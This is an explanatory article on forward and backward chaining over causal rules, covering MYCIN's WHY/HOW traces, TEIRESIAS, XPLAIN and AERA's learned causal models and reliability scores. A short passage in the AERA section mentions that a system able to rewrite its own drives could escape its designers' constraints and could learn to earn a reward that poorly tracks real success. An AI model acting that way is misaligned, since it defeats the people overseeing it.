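# Forward and backward chaining over learned causal rules, and what their traces show about machine reasoning

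## If-then rules and the two directions of reasoning

Forward chaining and backward chaining are two ways for a computer program to reason with if-then rules. Forward chaining starts from what the program has observed and derives what follows, while backward chaining starts from something the program has to prove or achieve and derives what would have to hold first. Expert systems of the 1970s, such as the medical adviser MYCIN, applied such procedures to rules that human specialists had supplied. Some designs for general-purpose AI apply them instead to small causal rules that the system learns for itself. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) describes one such design, AERA (the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), in which every prediction leaves a record of the rule, the input and the output. A person can read this record afterwards, and so in principle can the system.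 How much either can learn from it about the machine's reasoning depends a good deal on where the rules came from and in which direction the program ran them.

A rule has a condition and a conclusion. A fact is a statement that the system accepts without any condition, such as that a certain switch is up. Rules and facts together make up the knowledge base. A goal is a statement to prove or a state to bring about. A separate program, the inference engine, looks for rules with one side that matches a fact or goal it already has, and derives the other side. The engine works only on symbols. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a chapter of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), uses the wiring of a house as its running example, with symbols such as "up_s2" for "switch 2 is up". The names help only the human reader, since the computer has no access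 to their meaning.

### A lamp, a switch and a meter

Take a room with one mains lamp and nothing else on the circuit, and a program that holds these rules:

- if the switch is on, current flows;
- if current flows, there is light in the room;
- if current flows, the electricity meter turns.

Suppose a sensor reports that the switch is on. Chaining forward, the engine matches this fact to the condition of the switch rule and adds "current flows" to its known facts. That new fact matches the conditions of the other two rules, so the engine adds "light" and "the meter turns". The run then stops because no rule can add anything new. The three added facts are predictions. According to the textbook chapter, the engine needs each rule at most once, so a forward run over a fixed set of simple rules like these always ends, after no more steps than there are rules.

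Now suppose the room is dark and the program's goal is light. Chaining backward, the engine finds a rule with "light" as its conclusion and takes the rule's condition, "current flows", as a sub-goal. It then does the same with the switch rule, which gives the sub-goal "switch on". If the program controls the switch, it can achieve this sub-goal directly.

The backward run never touched the meter, whereas the forward run worked out that the meter would turn although nobody had asked. With three rules the difference hardly matters. With thousands it can decide whether the program finishes in time, because a forward run derives everything that follows from the facts and a backward run considers only what bears on the goal. For choosing actions the saving is easy to see in *Regression Planning*, another chapter of the same textbook. A robot has to be in the office holding coffee. Picking up coffee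 cannot be its last action, since the robot can do that only in the coffee shop and would then be in the wrong place. The last action must be a move into the office from next door, coffee in hand, and being next door with coffee becomes the new sub-goal. In general, if g is the set of conditions to reach and *act* is the last action before reaching them, the new set is

preconditions(*act*) ∪ (g \ effects(*act*)),

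that is, whatever the action requires, plus whatever part of g the action does not itself supply. The planner ignores any action that achieves no part of g, and rejects any that would undo part of it.

If one rule derives a from b and another derives b from a, backward search can loop forever unless the program checks for repeated goals. It can also pursue a sub-goal that nothing could achieve, such as putting an object in two places at once, because nobody specified that this is impossible.

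A program can also run rules backward from an observation, without having a goal. If a sensor detects light, the engine matches "light" to the conclusion of a rule, derives "current flows", and from that derives "switch on". The steps are the same as when light was the goal, but "switch on" is now a supposition about what has already happened rather than an action to take. AERA's papers call this an assumption, and it may be false, since the light could be coming from a battery lamp.

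### Deduction and abduction

The forward run is a deduction. If the rules are true and the switch is on, there must be light. This guarantee distinguishes deduction from other kinds of inference, as Igor Douven explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), but it does not ensure that the premises are true. If the bulb has burnt out, the circuit is broken and the prediction fails because the rule "if the switch is on, current flows" omitted the condition that the bulb is intact. Thórisson and Talbot (2018), in *Abduction, Deduction & Causal-Relational Models*, describe forward chaining over learned rules as deduction in the qualified sense that its conclusions are inevitable given the system's rules, which are only the best knowledge the system has at the time.

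Reasoning from the observed light back to the switch is abduction, a term that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined. His schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reproduces, starts from a surprising fact. If the fact would be a matter of course were some hypothesis true, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true, but the schema does not establish that it is.

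Poole and Mackworth's chapter *Abduction* has a version that a program can carry out. The programmer lists the statements that the program may assume. An explanation of an observation g is then a set H of these statements which, added to the knowledge base KB, implies g without implying a contradiction:

KB ∪ H ⊨ g and KB ∪ H ⊭ false.

The explanation is minimal if no smaller part of H would explain the observation. An observation often has several minimal explanations. If the lamp program has another rule, that a battery lamp causes light, then an observation of light has two minimal explanations, the switch and the battery lamp. If the observations also include the meter turning, only the switch explains both. The battery lamp may still be on, but it is no longer needed to explain the light. In the chapter's example, an alarm could mean fire or tampering, but once someone sees smoke, fire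 explains both the alarm and the smoke.

New information can therefore overturn an abductive conclusion even if all the earlier premises are still true, which cannot happen to a valid deduction. A harder problem is that the program can choose only among causes for which it has rules. If the light is daylight, and the program has no rule for daylight, it will choose what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot", a wrong explanation that ranks above the other wrong ones.

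Backward chaining and abduction differ, though usage varies. A backward search that ends in known facts has found a deductive proof, since the program could apply the same rules forward and reach the same conclusion. In abduction, the chain ends in something the program does not know but assumes anyway. Thórisson and Talbot use "abduction" more broadly, to include deriving sub-goals, and both processes do run from an effect to one of its possible causes. But a planner can use any cause that works, while explaining an effect requires identifying the cause that actually produced it.

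### What makes a rule causal

An engine could chain just as easily over the rule "if the meter turns, there is light". The rule predicts well in the room described above because current both produces the light and turns the meter. But it is useless as a guide to action, because spinning the meter by hand doesn't produce light.

The usual test for a causal rule is what happens under intervention, which *Foundations of Computational Agents* defines as an action that forces a variable to take a particular value, other than as a side-effect of manipulating the model's other variables. The chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models* states the test as an equality. The rule from switch to light is causal if the probability of light is the same when someone sets the switch as when someone merely observes it in that position. A barometer fails the test as a cause of storms, in an example from the Stanford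 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so that

P(storm | needle low) ≠ P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm),

where "do", in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, marks a value that someone has set.

A logical formula does not show which of its variables cause the others. In the textbook's example, a house light is on exactly when two switches are both up or both down. The formula is symmetric, so the states of any two of the three determine the third. But the switches control the light, and the light does not control the switches. If both switches are up and someone puts one down, the light goes out; the other switch does not move to keep it on. A program that computes the position of one switch from the light and the other switch has a logically equivalent rule, but it will be wrong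 about what happens when someone removes the bulb.

More observation does not always reveal which variable causes which. If A causes B and B causes C, the data show the same pattern of dependence as when B causes both A and C. An intervention can distinguish the two structures, provided it affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Giving patients a drug can fail this condition, because they may recover through a placebo effect even if the drug itself does nothing. Taking the drug would then still be correlated with recovery, even when the experimenter freely chooses who receives it.

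Thórisson and Talbot argue that running each rule in both directions will tend to weed out merely correlational rules. In their example, a cause α has two effects, β and γ, that appear together. Four rules fit the system's observations: β predicts γ, γ predicts β, and α predicts each of them. All four predict well. But a system that removes β to get rid of γ will fail, and the failure counts against the rule it relied on. After enough such attempts, only the two rules that start from α should survive.

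This argument rests on examples, not an experiment, and it applies only where the system acts, because a rule is tested only when the system uses it to reach a goal. The paper's other example shows that even successful action can leave a wrong rule uncorrected. Someone repeatedly presses two buttons together and a lamp comes on, though only one button has any effect. A system that copies the double press will turn on the lamp and have no reason to drop the rule that both buttons are needed. To discover the mistake, it would have to press one button alone, and it has no particular reason to do that when its goal is to turn on the lamp.

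### Rules that a system learns

When people write the rules, they decide what each symbol stands for and which side of a rule is the cause, and they can justify those decisions later. Experts can also curate and refine the rule set, which *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs* (2025) lists among the main advantages of expert systems. A learning system starts with much less. In Thórisson and Talbot's scheme, it sees one event follow another and hypothesizes a rule that the first caused the second. For example, it may see that someone eats an apple and is no longer hungry. The system keeps the rules that predict best and deletes the rest, so the rules behind a past action may no longer be in memory.

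Learned rules can also be hard to read. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) predicts the next event in a sequence with a neural network in which some units act as rule conditions. The researchers suspect that these units can become entangled, so that they contribute to predictions jointly and no single unit represents a meaningful rule. Simplifying the conditions left fewer rules active for each prediction but sometimes made the predictions worse.

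A readable rule may not show how the system arrived at it. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), language models produce readable models from tables of data. The researchers repeated 24 runs of one language model, Sol, but banned it from calling an existing learning algorithm or writing one into a helper script. Average error on seven datasets rose from 20.7 to 22.9 per cent. The search method evidently affected the quality of the result, but according to the paper, a reader of the finished rules could not tell which method had produced them. For the restricted runs, the researchers also required a comment in each helper script explaining its purpose.

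### Four questions about a record

A *trace* is a linked record of the steps a system took to reach a prediction, goal or action. A rule's *provenance* is the record of the observations or reasoning that led the system to adopt it. A *faithful explanation* describes the process that actually produced the output, rather than a plausible story about it. An *opaque learner* is a system, such as a neural network, that stores what it has learned in numbers with no directly readable meaning. Researchers can extract readable rules that imitate an opaque learner, and use them to explain it if they match its behaviour closely. But the learner may still reach its answers some other way, so the explanation can match the outputs without being faithful.

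If a system reasons by rules and keeps a record, one can ask which steps ran, why the system has the rules it used, whether those rules are true, and whether a person can understand the record.

A trace shows which steps ran. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 5.3*, describe two commands for exploring one. "How" returns the rule that proved a statement, and the user can then ask how the program proved each of that rule's conditions. "Why" goes in the other direction, from a question the program has asked the user up to the rule that needed the answer. In the lamp program, asking how it derived "light" leads to "current flows", and from there to the switch. The explanation is faithful if the engine recorded the steps as it ran the rules, rather than afterwards.

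To explain why the system holds the rule "current causes light", we need to know where the rule came from. If the rule was hand-written, we can ask whoever wrote it, but if it was learned, the system must have kept a record of the occasions when current and light occurred together and any tests the rule has passed since.

Whether the rule is true depends on how the world works, and even a complete trace with complete provenance may not establish it. A program that had learned "the meter causes light" would produce an orderly trace and could support the rule with hundreds of correct predictions. To find the mistake, someone would have to turn the meter by hand or already know how meters work.

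A person can easily follow a record of three rules, but a large number of rules can make a rule-based system lose the readability that was its main attraction. People who built expert systems met this problem early. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, reviewed the first attempts at explanation, which showed the user an edited version of the proof, and found that they helped with debugging knowledge bases but were of limited value to most users.

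## MYCIN and the first explanations read from rule traces

The best-known of these early explanation facilities belonged to MYCIN, a program that physicians and computer scientists at Stanford began building in 1972 to advise doctors on treating serious bacterial infections. One of its rules concludes that an organism is probably *Neisseria* if it is round and Gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a dye that laboratories use to sort bacteria into two groups. Because such evidence is seldom conclusive, every conclusion carries a certainty factor, here 0.8, where 1 means certain.

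MYCIN chained backward from its top goal, which was to recommend a therapy. To do that, it had to determine which organisms to treat, which meant identifying whatever the laboratory had grown from the patient's samples. For each goal, the program tried every rule that could settle it. When a sub-goal was something the doctor could report, such as the result of a stain, MYCIN asked. The doctor therefore faced a long series of questions during a consultation, some with no obvious bearing on the patient.

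### WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanation commands began as a debugging aid. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, its developer Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which displayed the code of the rule behind the current question. The group realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a physician, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY, added a second command, HOW, and built the record that both read.

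*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) calls this record the history tree. Each node represents a goal and lists the rules MYCIN tried, whether each succeeded, why any failed, and any question MYCIN asked the doctor about that goal. When a rule's condition created a sub-goal, the sub-goal appears below the node that contains the rule. MYCIN moves up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW.

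In one example, MYCIN has asked fourteen questions and now asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program restates the question as "why is it important to determine this?" and answers that the information will help to determine the organism's category. It then displays the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

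A second WHY moves up one goal and shows that another rule needs the category to determine the organism's identity. The doctor then moves down the chain by asking HOW the program reached its conclusion about oxygen, and MYCIN displays the rule it used and the conclusion's certainty. When the doctor asks HOW about the Gram stain, the answer is that the doctor supplied the result in response to question 11.

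MYCIN can also use the tree to explain why something did not happen. If the doctor asks why it ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN finds the one rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and reports that it never tried that rule, because the rule requires a round organism and this one is a rod.

These explanations are faithful because the program recorded each step as it ran. In a draft book chapter, *Explanation* (1980), Davis ranked accuracy above comprehensibility and admitted to the temptation to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive. He also acknowledged the assumption that a replay of what a program did can serve as an explanation. He thought this reasonable for MYCIN because its rules came from people trying to set down their own reasoning. For a program that diagnosed by computing probabilities, he doubted that a physician could understand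 a replay at any level of detail.

### What TEIRESIAS added

Davis developed the commands as part of TEIRESIAS, a program that stood between MYCIN and the medical expert. It let the user adjust the level of detail. Typing "WHY 4" climbed about four-tenths of the way to the top goal and compressed the steps in between into a single answer. To measure the distance, TEIRESIAS gave each rule a length of

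−log(certainty factor),

so that a rule true by definition, with a factor of 1, had length zero and less certain rules counted for more. Davis called the measure clearly imperfect. Certainty factors are not probabilities, and the formula ignores what the user already knows.

Using the record to repair the rules was more important. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) demonstrates this on a fault that Davis created by deleting a rule. MYCIN wrongly listed *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a cause of an infection and missed two other organisms. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule that had produced the *Pseudomonas* conclusion. Davis, acting as the expert, accepted the rule but replied that one of its conditions should have been false. The condition was that the organism's category was unknown, but MYCIN should have identified the organism as one of the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then went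 back a step, showed the two rules that might have established this and the condition on which each had failed, and prompted him to say whether a rule was missing.

The expert typed in a rule. TEIRESIAS misread the English at first and needed several corrections. It then reported that most rules of this type also include a condition about where the organism entered the body, and offered to add one. When MYCIN reran the case, all three errors were gone because a second rule that needed the category could now succeed.

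TEIRESIAS stored the new rule with its author, the date, the patient who had prompted it and a reason, which the expert had to type. Davis required the reason because the project's experts had sometimes been astonished by an older rule and wondered why anyone had added it. In the demonstration, the reason is that MYCIN had failed to conclude the category, which let another rule reach a wrong identity. This record is useful to a later reader who wants to know why the knowledge base needed another rule, but it includes no medical grounds for believing this one.

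Davis saw the gap, which also appears in another MYCIN rule that takes a Gram-negative rod caught in hospital as weak evidence for *Pseudomonas*. A user might ask why, and the answer is that certain bacteria are very common in hospitals. MYCIN had no representation of this fact, and typing WHY again would only have moved up to the next goal. Much of the process for choosing drugs was also inaccessible to both commands, because it ran in ordinary program code outside the rules.

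### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) that he understood every word but could not see why the rule was correct. This became a practical problem when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, because students need to know why a rule holds, while a physician who already knows it may only need a reminder.

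The explanation, which Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, sets out link by link, is short:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug settles in growing bones → the teeth discolour permanently → an undesirable change to the body → do not give the drug.

MYCIN's rule connects the first step of this chain directly to the last. For a six-year-old patient, a complete record of the run would contain the age, the rule and the decision to withhold the drug. The three middle links would not appear, because MYCIN did not contain them.

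Clancey was not sure that the rule's author had skipped any steps. Physicians he asked to justify rules they believed and followed often could not, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. There is also little point in running the links, because they are the same for every child, and a rule that goes straight from age to drug gives the same advice with less work. Wallis and Shortliffe describe a similar rule, which recommends combining carbenicillin with a second type of antibiotic but does not mention that the two drugs reinforce each other.

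Knowing the reason for a rule matters in unusual cases. If an infection may kill the child and tetracycline would stop it, a doctor who knows that the rule is there to prevent stained teeth knows to break it. In Clancey's other example, freak winds carried *Coccidioides*, a fungus of California's San Joaquin Valley, to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it caused an outbreak of meningitis among people who had not been to the valley. A physician can work this out from how infections spread, but MYCIN had only the rules that the outbreak violated.

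Causal grounds, which Clancey called support knowledge, were one of three things he found missing. Another was strategy, the reason for taking goals in a certain order. If a doctor wondered why MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids, the true answer was that the alcoholism rule had a lower number. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when people had entered them. In other places the order was deliberate. Rule writers put the condition "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial" so that the program would work from the general to the particular, but MYCIN had no record of this purpose and could not explain it.

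The third was structure, the relations among the concepts in the rules. The knowledge base never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The alcoholism rule shows the effect on a trace. It requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. Alcoholism is the medical evidence, while the age condition keeps the system from asking the doctor whether a child drinks. The engine treated both conditions the same way, and WHY printed them without distinguishing their purposes.

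A reader also could not tell from a MYCIN rule what caused what. Some rules classified an organism by its properties, and others relied on definitions or common knowledge, such as the fact that a male patient is not pregnant. Some causal rules went from cause to effect, and others from effect to cause. One rule concluded that a patient had not received steroids if the patient's immune system was not suppressed. Steroids suppress immunity, so the rule inferred the absence of a cause from the absence of its effect. Backward chaining in MYCIN therefore went from a conclusion to the evidence for it, which could be a cause, an effect or neither. The certainty factors were also hard to interpret, because in causal rules they generally combined the strength of the evidence with a judgement of how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment.

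Clancey saw two difficulties with writing the missing links into the rules. First, the links have no natural end. Asking how the drug settles in bone soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. In practice, people stop asking when an explanation reaches something familiar, but a familiar explanation can be false. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biological research has discredited this explanation, though it remains a good way to remember the rule.

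The second difficulty is that a causal account may be a poor guide to diagnosis. Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to a standard sequence: an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and produces symptoms. The rule about alcoholism makes sense in these terms, because alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. But doctors very often infer the organism's route from the diagnosis, so a program that had to establish the route first would often lack the evidence to do so. Clancey thought the causal knowledge had to be kept alongside the diagnostic rules and partly duplicate them.

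### Which explanations persuade users

The MYCIN group surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The survey did not settle which kind of explanation would help most.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested traces, justifications and strategy explanations, which correspond closely to Clancey's distinctions. A justification gives the grounds for the steps in a trace, and a strategy explanation describes the overall plan. Twenty practising auditors used a simulated auditing expert system in a laboratory, and the researchers measured how the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about its conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications had the largest effect.

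Twenty people is a small sample, though they were professionals judging the kind of work they do. A controlled experiment with 260 students, who used a simulated system to match products with manufacturing processes, had a similar result. Justifications improved the students' general opinion of the system, and they even rated it easier to use, although the justifications had not made it so. This broad effect is a reason for caution, because Ye and Johnson expected their result to carry over to fields where decisions matter a great deal and nobody can readily check whether they are correct. In such fields, a justification can persuade people whether or not it is sound, and measuring acceptance does not show whether it is.

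### Keeping the reasons

By 1981 William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had identified the same fault as Clancey. Existing systems explained themselves by translating their code, or a trace of its execution, into English. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* points out that this can describe what a program did but typically cannot show that it was reasonable. Programmers need the knowledge that would show this only while writing the program, and it does not appear in the finished code.

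His remedy was to have a computer write the program and record how it did so. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, applied this to advice on doses of digitalis, a heart drug with a narrow margin between a useful dose and a dangerous one. XPLAIN starts with separate stores of facts about the domain and general principles of treatment. The facts include causal ones, for example that low potassium in the blood and digitalis each make the heart more prone to fire on its own. One principle is to reduce the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. An automatic programmer applies the principles to the facts, breaking the goal "give digitalis safely" into smaller and smaller steps until it has working code, and saves the whole derivation.

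The finished program can be as terse as a MYCIN rule. It prompts for the potassium level and lowers the dose if the level is low. If the doctor asks why the level is needed, XPLAIN looks up the derivation of that step and displays an explanation that low potassium and digitalis have the same dangerous effect on the heart. A similar derivation for the tetracycline rule would have recorded the reason for it, which is the drug's effect on bones and teeth.

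XPLAIN's explanations still go no deeper than the facts someone gave the automatic programmer. If one of those facts is false, XPLAIN will derive a wrong rule and a coherent justification for it. Clancey later became wary of treating such explanations as proof that a rule is correct. By 1993 he preferred to call them design rationales, which should record what was wrong with the previous version. He expected that people could find reasons for and against almost any rule as circumstances changed.

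XPLAIN's method also requires a derivation, and MYCIN never had one. When Clancey and his colleagues reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they spent many hours with the original authors working out what particular rules and conditions were for. The history tree recorded every rule that MYCIN had tried on a patient, and the condition on which a rule failed, but the reasons for the rules had to come from the people who wrote them.

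## How AERA runs one causal rule in both directions

An AERA system learns most of its rules from experience, so there is usually no author to ask about them. Programmers supply a small amount of starting code, called the seed, and the system may eventually have thousands of rules. Each rule always has the supposed cause on the left and the effect on the right, whereas MYCIN's rules mixed the two causal directions. The system runs a rule forward to predict and backward to plan.

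Eric Nivel and Kristinn R. Thórisson designed AERA with colleagues at several European institutions. Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines still develop it, and OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* gives it a second name, Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* explains how AERA runs its rules. *Replicode* (Nivel and Thórisson, 2013) specifies the programming language of both the seed and the learned rules, and supplies some details missing from the other account. An AERA system has a memory, which holds its observations, predictions, goals and rules, and an executive, a fixed program that looks for matches among them and runs the matching rules.

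### Facts with a time and a likelihood

The basic item in memory is a fact. It has a content, such as "lamp 1, brightness, 40", a likelihood between 0 and 1, and a time interval, in microseconds, during which the system treats the content as true. A counter-fact has the same parts but records an absence. A sensor reading enters memory with a likelihood of 1 and covers a single instant. Nivel and Thórisson call the likelihood a confidence value and say it is not a probability.

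Facts expire when their interval ends. Two facts in memory can also contradict each other, for example when a camera gives two different values for the blue component of an object's colour. AERA allows this because it does not treat any fact as certain.

A prediction is an outer fact that points to an inner fact. The inner fact might be "light from 20:00 to 20:05", with a likelihood that this will come true. The outer fact has its own interval, during which the prediction stands. A goal has the same structure, except that its inner fact describes a state to reach.

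Each rule has only one input and one output, so when a rule depends on several conditions, AERA combines them into a composite state. This state holds only while the intervals of its parts overlap, and its likelihood is the lowest of its parts' likelihoods. A composite state might describe a bus by its colour, line number and licence plate. In backward chaining, if AERA has a goal that matches one part, such as the line number, it derives further goals for the parts it has not yet observed, because looking for licence plates may help it find a bus.

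### Two patterns and two sets of guards

AERA's papers call a causal rule a model. A model has a left pattern, a right pattern and two sets of equations called guards. The guards compute output values from input values, with one set for forward chaining and the other for backward chaining.

Take the rule from the lamp example that current causes light, and suppose the lamp needs a tenth of a second to light up. The left pattern is "current flows from T₀ to T₁" and the right pattern is "light from T₂ to T₃". The guards are:

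forward: T₂ = T₀ + 0.1 s, T₃ = T₁ + 0.1 s

backward: T₀ = T₂ − 0.1 s, T₁ = T₃ − 0.1 s

If current starts at eight o'clock, AERA uses the rule to predict light a tenth of a second later. When the goal is light at eight, it uses the same rule to set a sub-goal of starting the current a tenth of a second earlier.

Guards can also compute quantities. Nivel and Thórisson give the example of a robot that can lift its hand by a chosen distance d. If the hand starts at position p₀, the forward guard computes the new position, p₁ = p₀ + d, and the backward guard computes the distance to command, d = p₁ − p₀. With the hand at 25, AERA predicts that a command to lift it by 10 will bring it to 35, and if the goal is 35, it computes a command of 10. AERA's 2013 implementation allowed only linear guards that it could invert. This excludes y = x², because y = 9 could come from either 3 or −3.

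A backward step may need more than an invertible equation. The goal "hand at 35" does not include the hand's starting position, which the system needs to compute the distance. In Nivel and Thórisson's example, a second rule supplies the position after the system has observed where the hand is. If no rule supplies the position, the command still contains an unknown, and AERA never sends it to the robot.

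The more recent *ABA Argument Graphs with Constraints* (Thompson and Thórisson, 2024) handles unknowns differently. It extends a program that AERA uses to explain itself, so that a backward chain can include an unknown along with the equation it must satisfy. The goal can then be for any available hand to reach position 35. The program fills in the hand, starting position and distance as it finds them, and abandons a line of reasoning if a value breaks a stated limit, such as a maximum distance of 50.

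### From a match to a prediction or a sub-goal

Suppose a sensor reports that the switch is on. The reading matches the left pattern of the rule "if the switch is on, current flows". The executive applies the forward guards and adds to memory a prediction that current will flow and an *instantiated model*, which points to the rule, the reading and the prediction. The prediction then matches the left patterns of the rules for light and for the meter, and the executive adds a prediction and an instantiated model for each. A person can follow the pointers from the prediction of light back to the switch.

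AERA then checks its predictions. For each one, the executive creates a small program called a monitor, which collects evidence for and against the prediction until its deadline. The evidence with the highest likelihood decides the outcome. If the prediction of current fails, the executive cancels everything it derived from that prediction, including the predictions of light and of the turning meter.

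If no evidence arrives, the executive declares a failure and adds a counter-fact, such as "no light". A reader cannot tell from the counter-fact alone whether the room was dark or the system dropped the sensor reading because it was busy with something else. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, the executive lowers the counter-fact's likelihood to allow for dropped readings.

In backward chaining, AERA matches a goal of light against the rules' right patterns, and the backward guards produce the sub-goals "current flows" and then "switch on". If a rule's left pattern is a command, such as "flip the switch", AERA can send the resulting sub-goal to a device to execute. The device reports what it did, which may fall short of the command if the hardware could not do more. The device's report enters memory as an ordinary observation, so a reader can compare it with the command.

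A chain of sub-goals starts from a drive, a top-level goal that the programmer supplies. The designers did not let the system rewrite its drives, because a system that could change its own motivations could escape the constraints they had set. Drives are general, such as "keep operating successfully", and no sensor can observe whether the system has met them. The programmer therefore also writes a top-level model, a rule that links the drive to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. According to Nivel and Thórisson, each drive has only one top-level model, and it makes no predictions because nothing could confirm them. As a result, the system can learn better ways to earn the reward, but the programmer must judge whether the reward is a good sign of success, because the system's monitors cannot detect when it isn't.

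It is harder to establish what AERA records for a backward step than for a forward one. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* mentions instantiated models only in connection with predictions. In Nivel and Thórisson's specification, whenever a rule produces an output, the executive leaves a marker that points to the instantiated model, the input and the output. The specification explicitly includes goals among these outputs, so the step from "light" to "current flows" should be as traceable as the step from current to light. The README of OpenAERA, the current implementation, warns new users that an instantiated model omits the times in the left-hand fact. According to the specification, AERA omits them because the fact that contains the instantiated model already carries them.

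### Rules about the running of rules

AERA stores an instantiated model in memory as the content of a fact, so the model can match the pattern of another rule. AERA therefore needs no separate mechanism to hold rules about its own rules.

The rule "if current flows, there is light" fails when the bulb has burnt out. AERA can handle this with a *pre-condition*, a second rule with a run of the first on its right side. A positive pre-condition might be "if the bulb is intact, the light rule will succeed when it runs", and a negative one might be "if the bulb is broken, the light rule will fail". AERA can learn pre-conditions from past successes and failures, as it learns other rules.

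Before running a rule, the executive checks its pre-conditions. Nivel and Thórisson give the details:

- a rule without pre-conditions runs whenever something matches it;
- a rule with only positive pre-conditions needs at least one of them to predict success;
- a rule with only negative pre-conditions runs unless one of them predicts failure;
- if a rule has both kinds and they disagree, the prediction with the highest confidence decides.

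If one pre-condition predicts with confidence 0.7 that the light rule will succeed, and another predicts with confidence 0.8 that it will fail, the rule does not run. The OpenAERA implementation may not fully support this yet. A table in its README marks which functions the developers have demonstrated, visualised, commented or documented, and the entry for testing conflicting pre-conditions through goals has no marks.

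When pre-conditions block a forward run, the executive still computes the rule's prediction but hides it from other rules. This is AERA's silent mode. If the bulb looks broken and light appears anyway, the hidden prediction was correct and the pre-condition was wrong, and the system can learn from that error. The executive also adds a counter-fact to memory stating that the light rule matched an input but did not run. MYCIN's history tree similarly recorded failed rules and the condition that made each one fail.

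When the system is planning, however, the executive can turn an unmet pre-condition into a sub-goal. If the goal is light and the bulb is broken, the sub-goal is an intact bulb. Once the system observes that the bulb is intact, the pre-condition predicts that the light rule will succeed, and the system can step backward from light to "current flows". In the robot example, the rule that supplies the hand's starting position is also a pre-condition. It permits the lifting rule to run and passes it the missing number.

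A rule can also have an instantiated model on its left side, as a post-condition. Such a rule predicts what follows when another rule runs, or when that other rule matches an input but its pre-conditions stop it from running. The designers thought a system could also use this to learn its own routines, by recording which rules it runs in succession, and compile them into faster machine code. By 2013 they had implemented the means for a system to monitor and control itself in this way, but their demonstration system did not use it.

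### Reliability and likelihood

AERA scores each rule by how well it has predicted. Its reliability is

reliability = correct predictions / (attempts + 1).

The extra 1 in the denominator keeps a new rule from receiving a perfect score. A rule whose only prediction was correct has a reliability of 0.5, and a rule that is always correct approaches 1 but never reaches it. The formula equals the success rate multiplied by attempts / (attempts + 1), a measure of experience.

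Suppose the switch rule has been right 9 times out of 9, and the rule from current to light 8 times out of 9, because the bulb burnt out once. Their reliabilities are 9/10 = 0.9 and 8/10 = 0.8. If the next prediction of light is correct, the second rule's reliability rises to 9/11, or about 0.82. If it is wrong, the reliability falls to 8/11, or about 0.73.

The likelihood of a prediction or goal is the product of the reliabilities of all the rules in the chain that produced it:

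likelihood(x) = reliability(m₁) × reliability(m₂) × … × reliability(mₙ).

When a sensor detects that the switch is on, the system predicts "current flows" with a likelihood of 0.9 and light with a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the system starts from a goal of light with a likelihood of 1, it uses the same rules to derive the sub-goals "current flows", with a likelihood of 0.8, and "switch on", with a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

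The extra 1 lowers the scores of rules with little experience, and multiplying the scores treats the rules' failures as independent, so 0.72 should not be read as a 72 per cent chance of light. Long chains also score badly even if every rule is good. After ten steps with a reliability of 0.9 each, the likelihood is about 0.35. In AERA, a prediction or goal can no longer match any rule once its likelihood falls below a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, a chain of such rules would stop at the seventh step. The system can raise the threshold when it is short of time, which shortens its chains of reasoning.

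Nivel and Thórisson's specification multiplies success rates without the extra 1, so the chain from switch to light would have a confidence of 1 × 8/9, or about 0.89. Anyone comparing likelihoods from two versions of AERA therefore needs to know which formula produced them.

Reliability also determines whether a rule stays in use. Below one threshold, a rule makes only silent predictions, through which its reliability can recover. Below a second, lower threshold, the executive deletes it. Reliability changes slowly for a rule with a long record. After 900 correct predictions in a row, a rule that then failed 100 times would still have a reliability of about 0.9. The executive therefore decides whether to suspend a rule using a second score, which is based on a fixed, smaller amount of evidence and falls faster when circumstances change.

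### Which chaining jobs run

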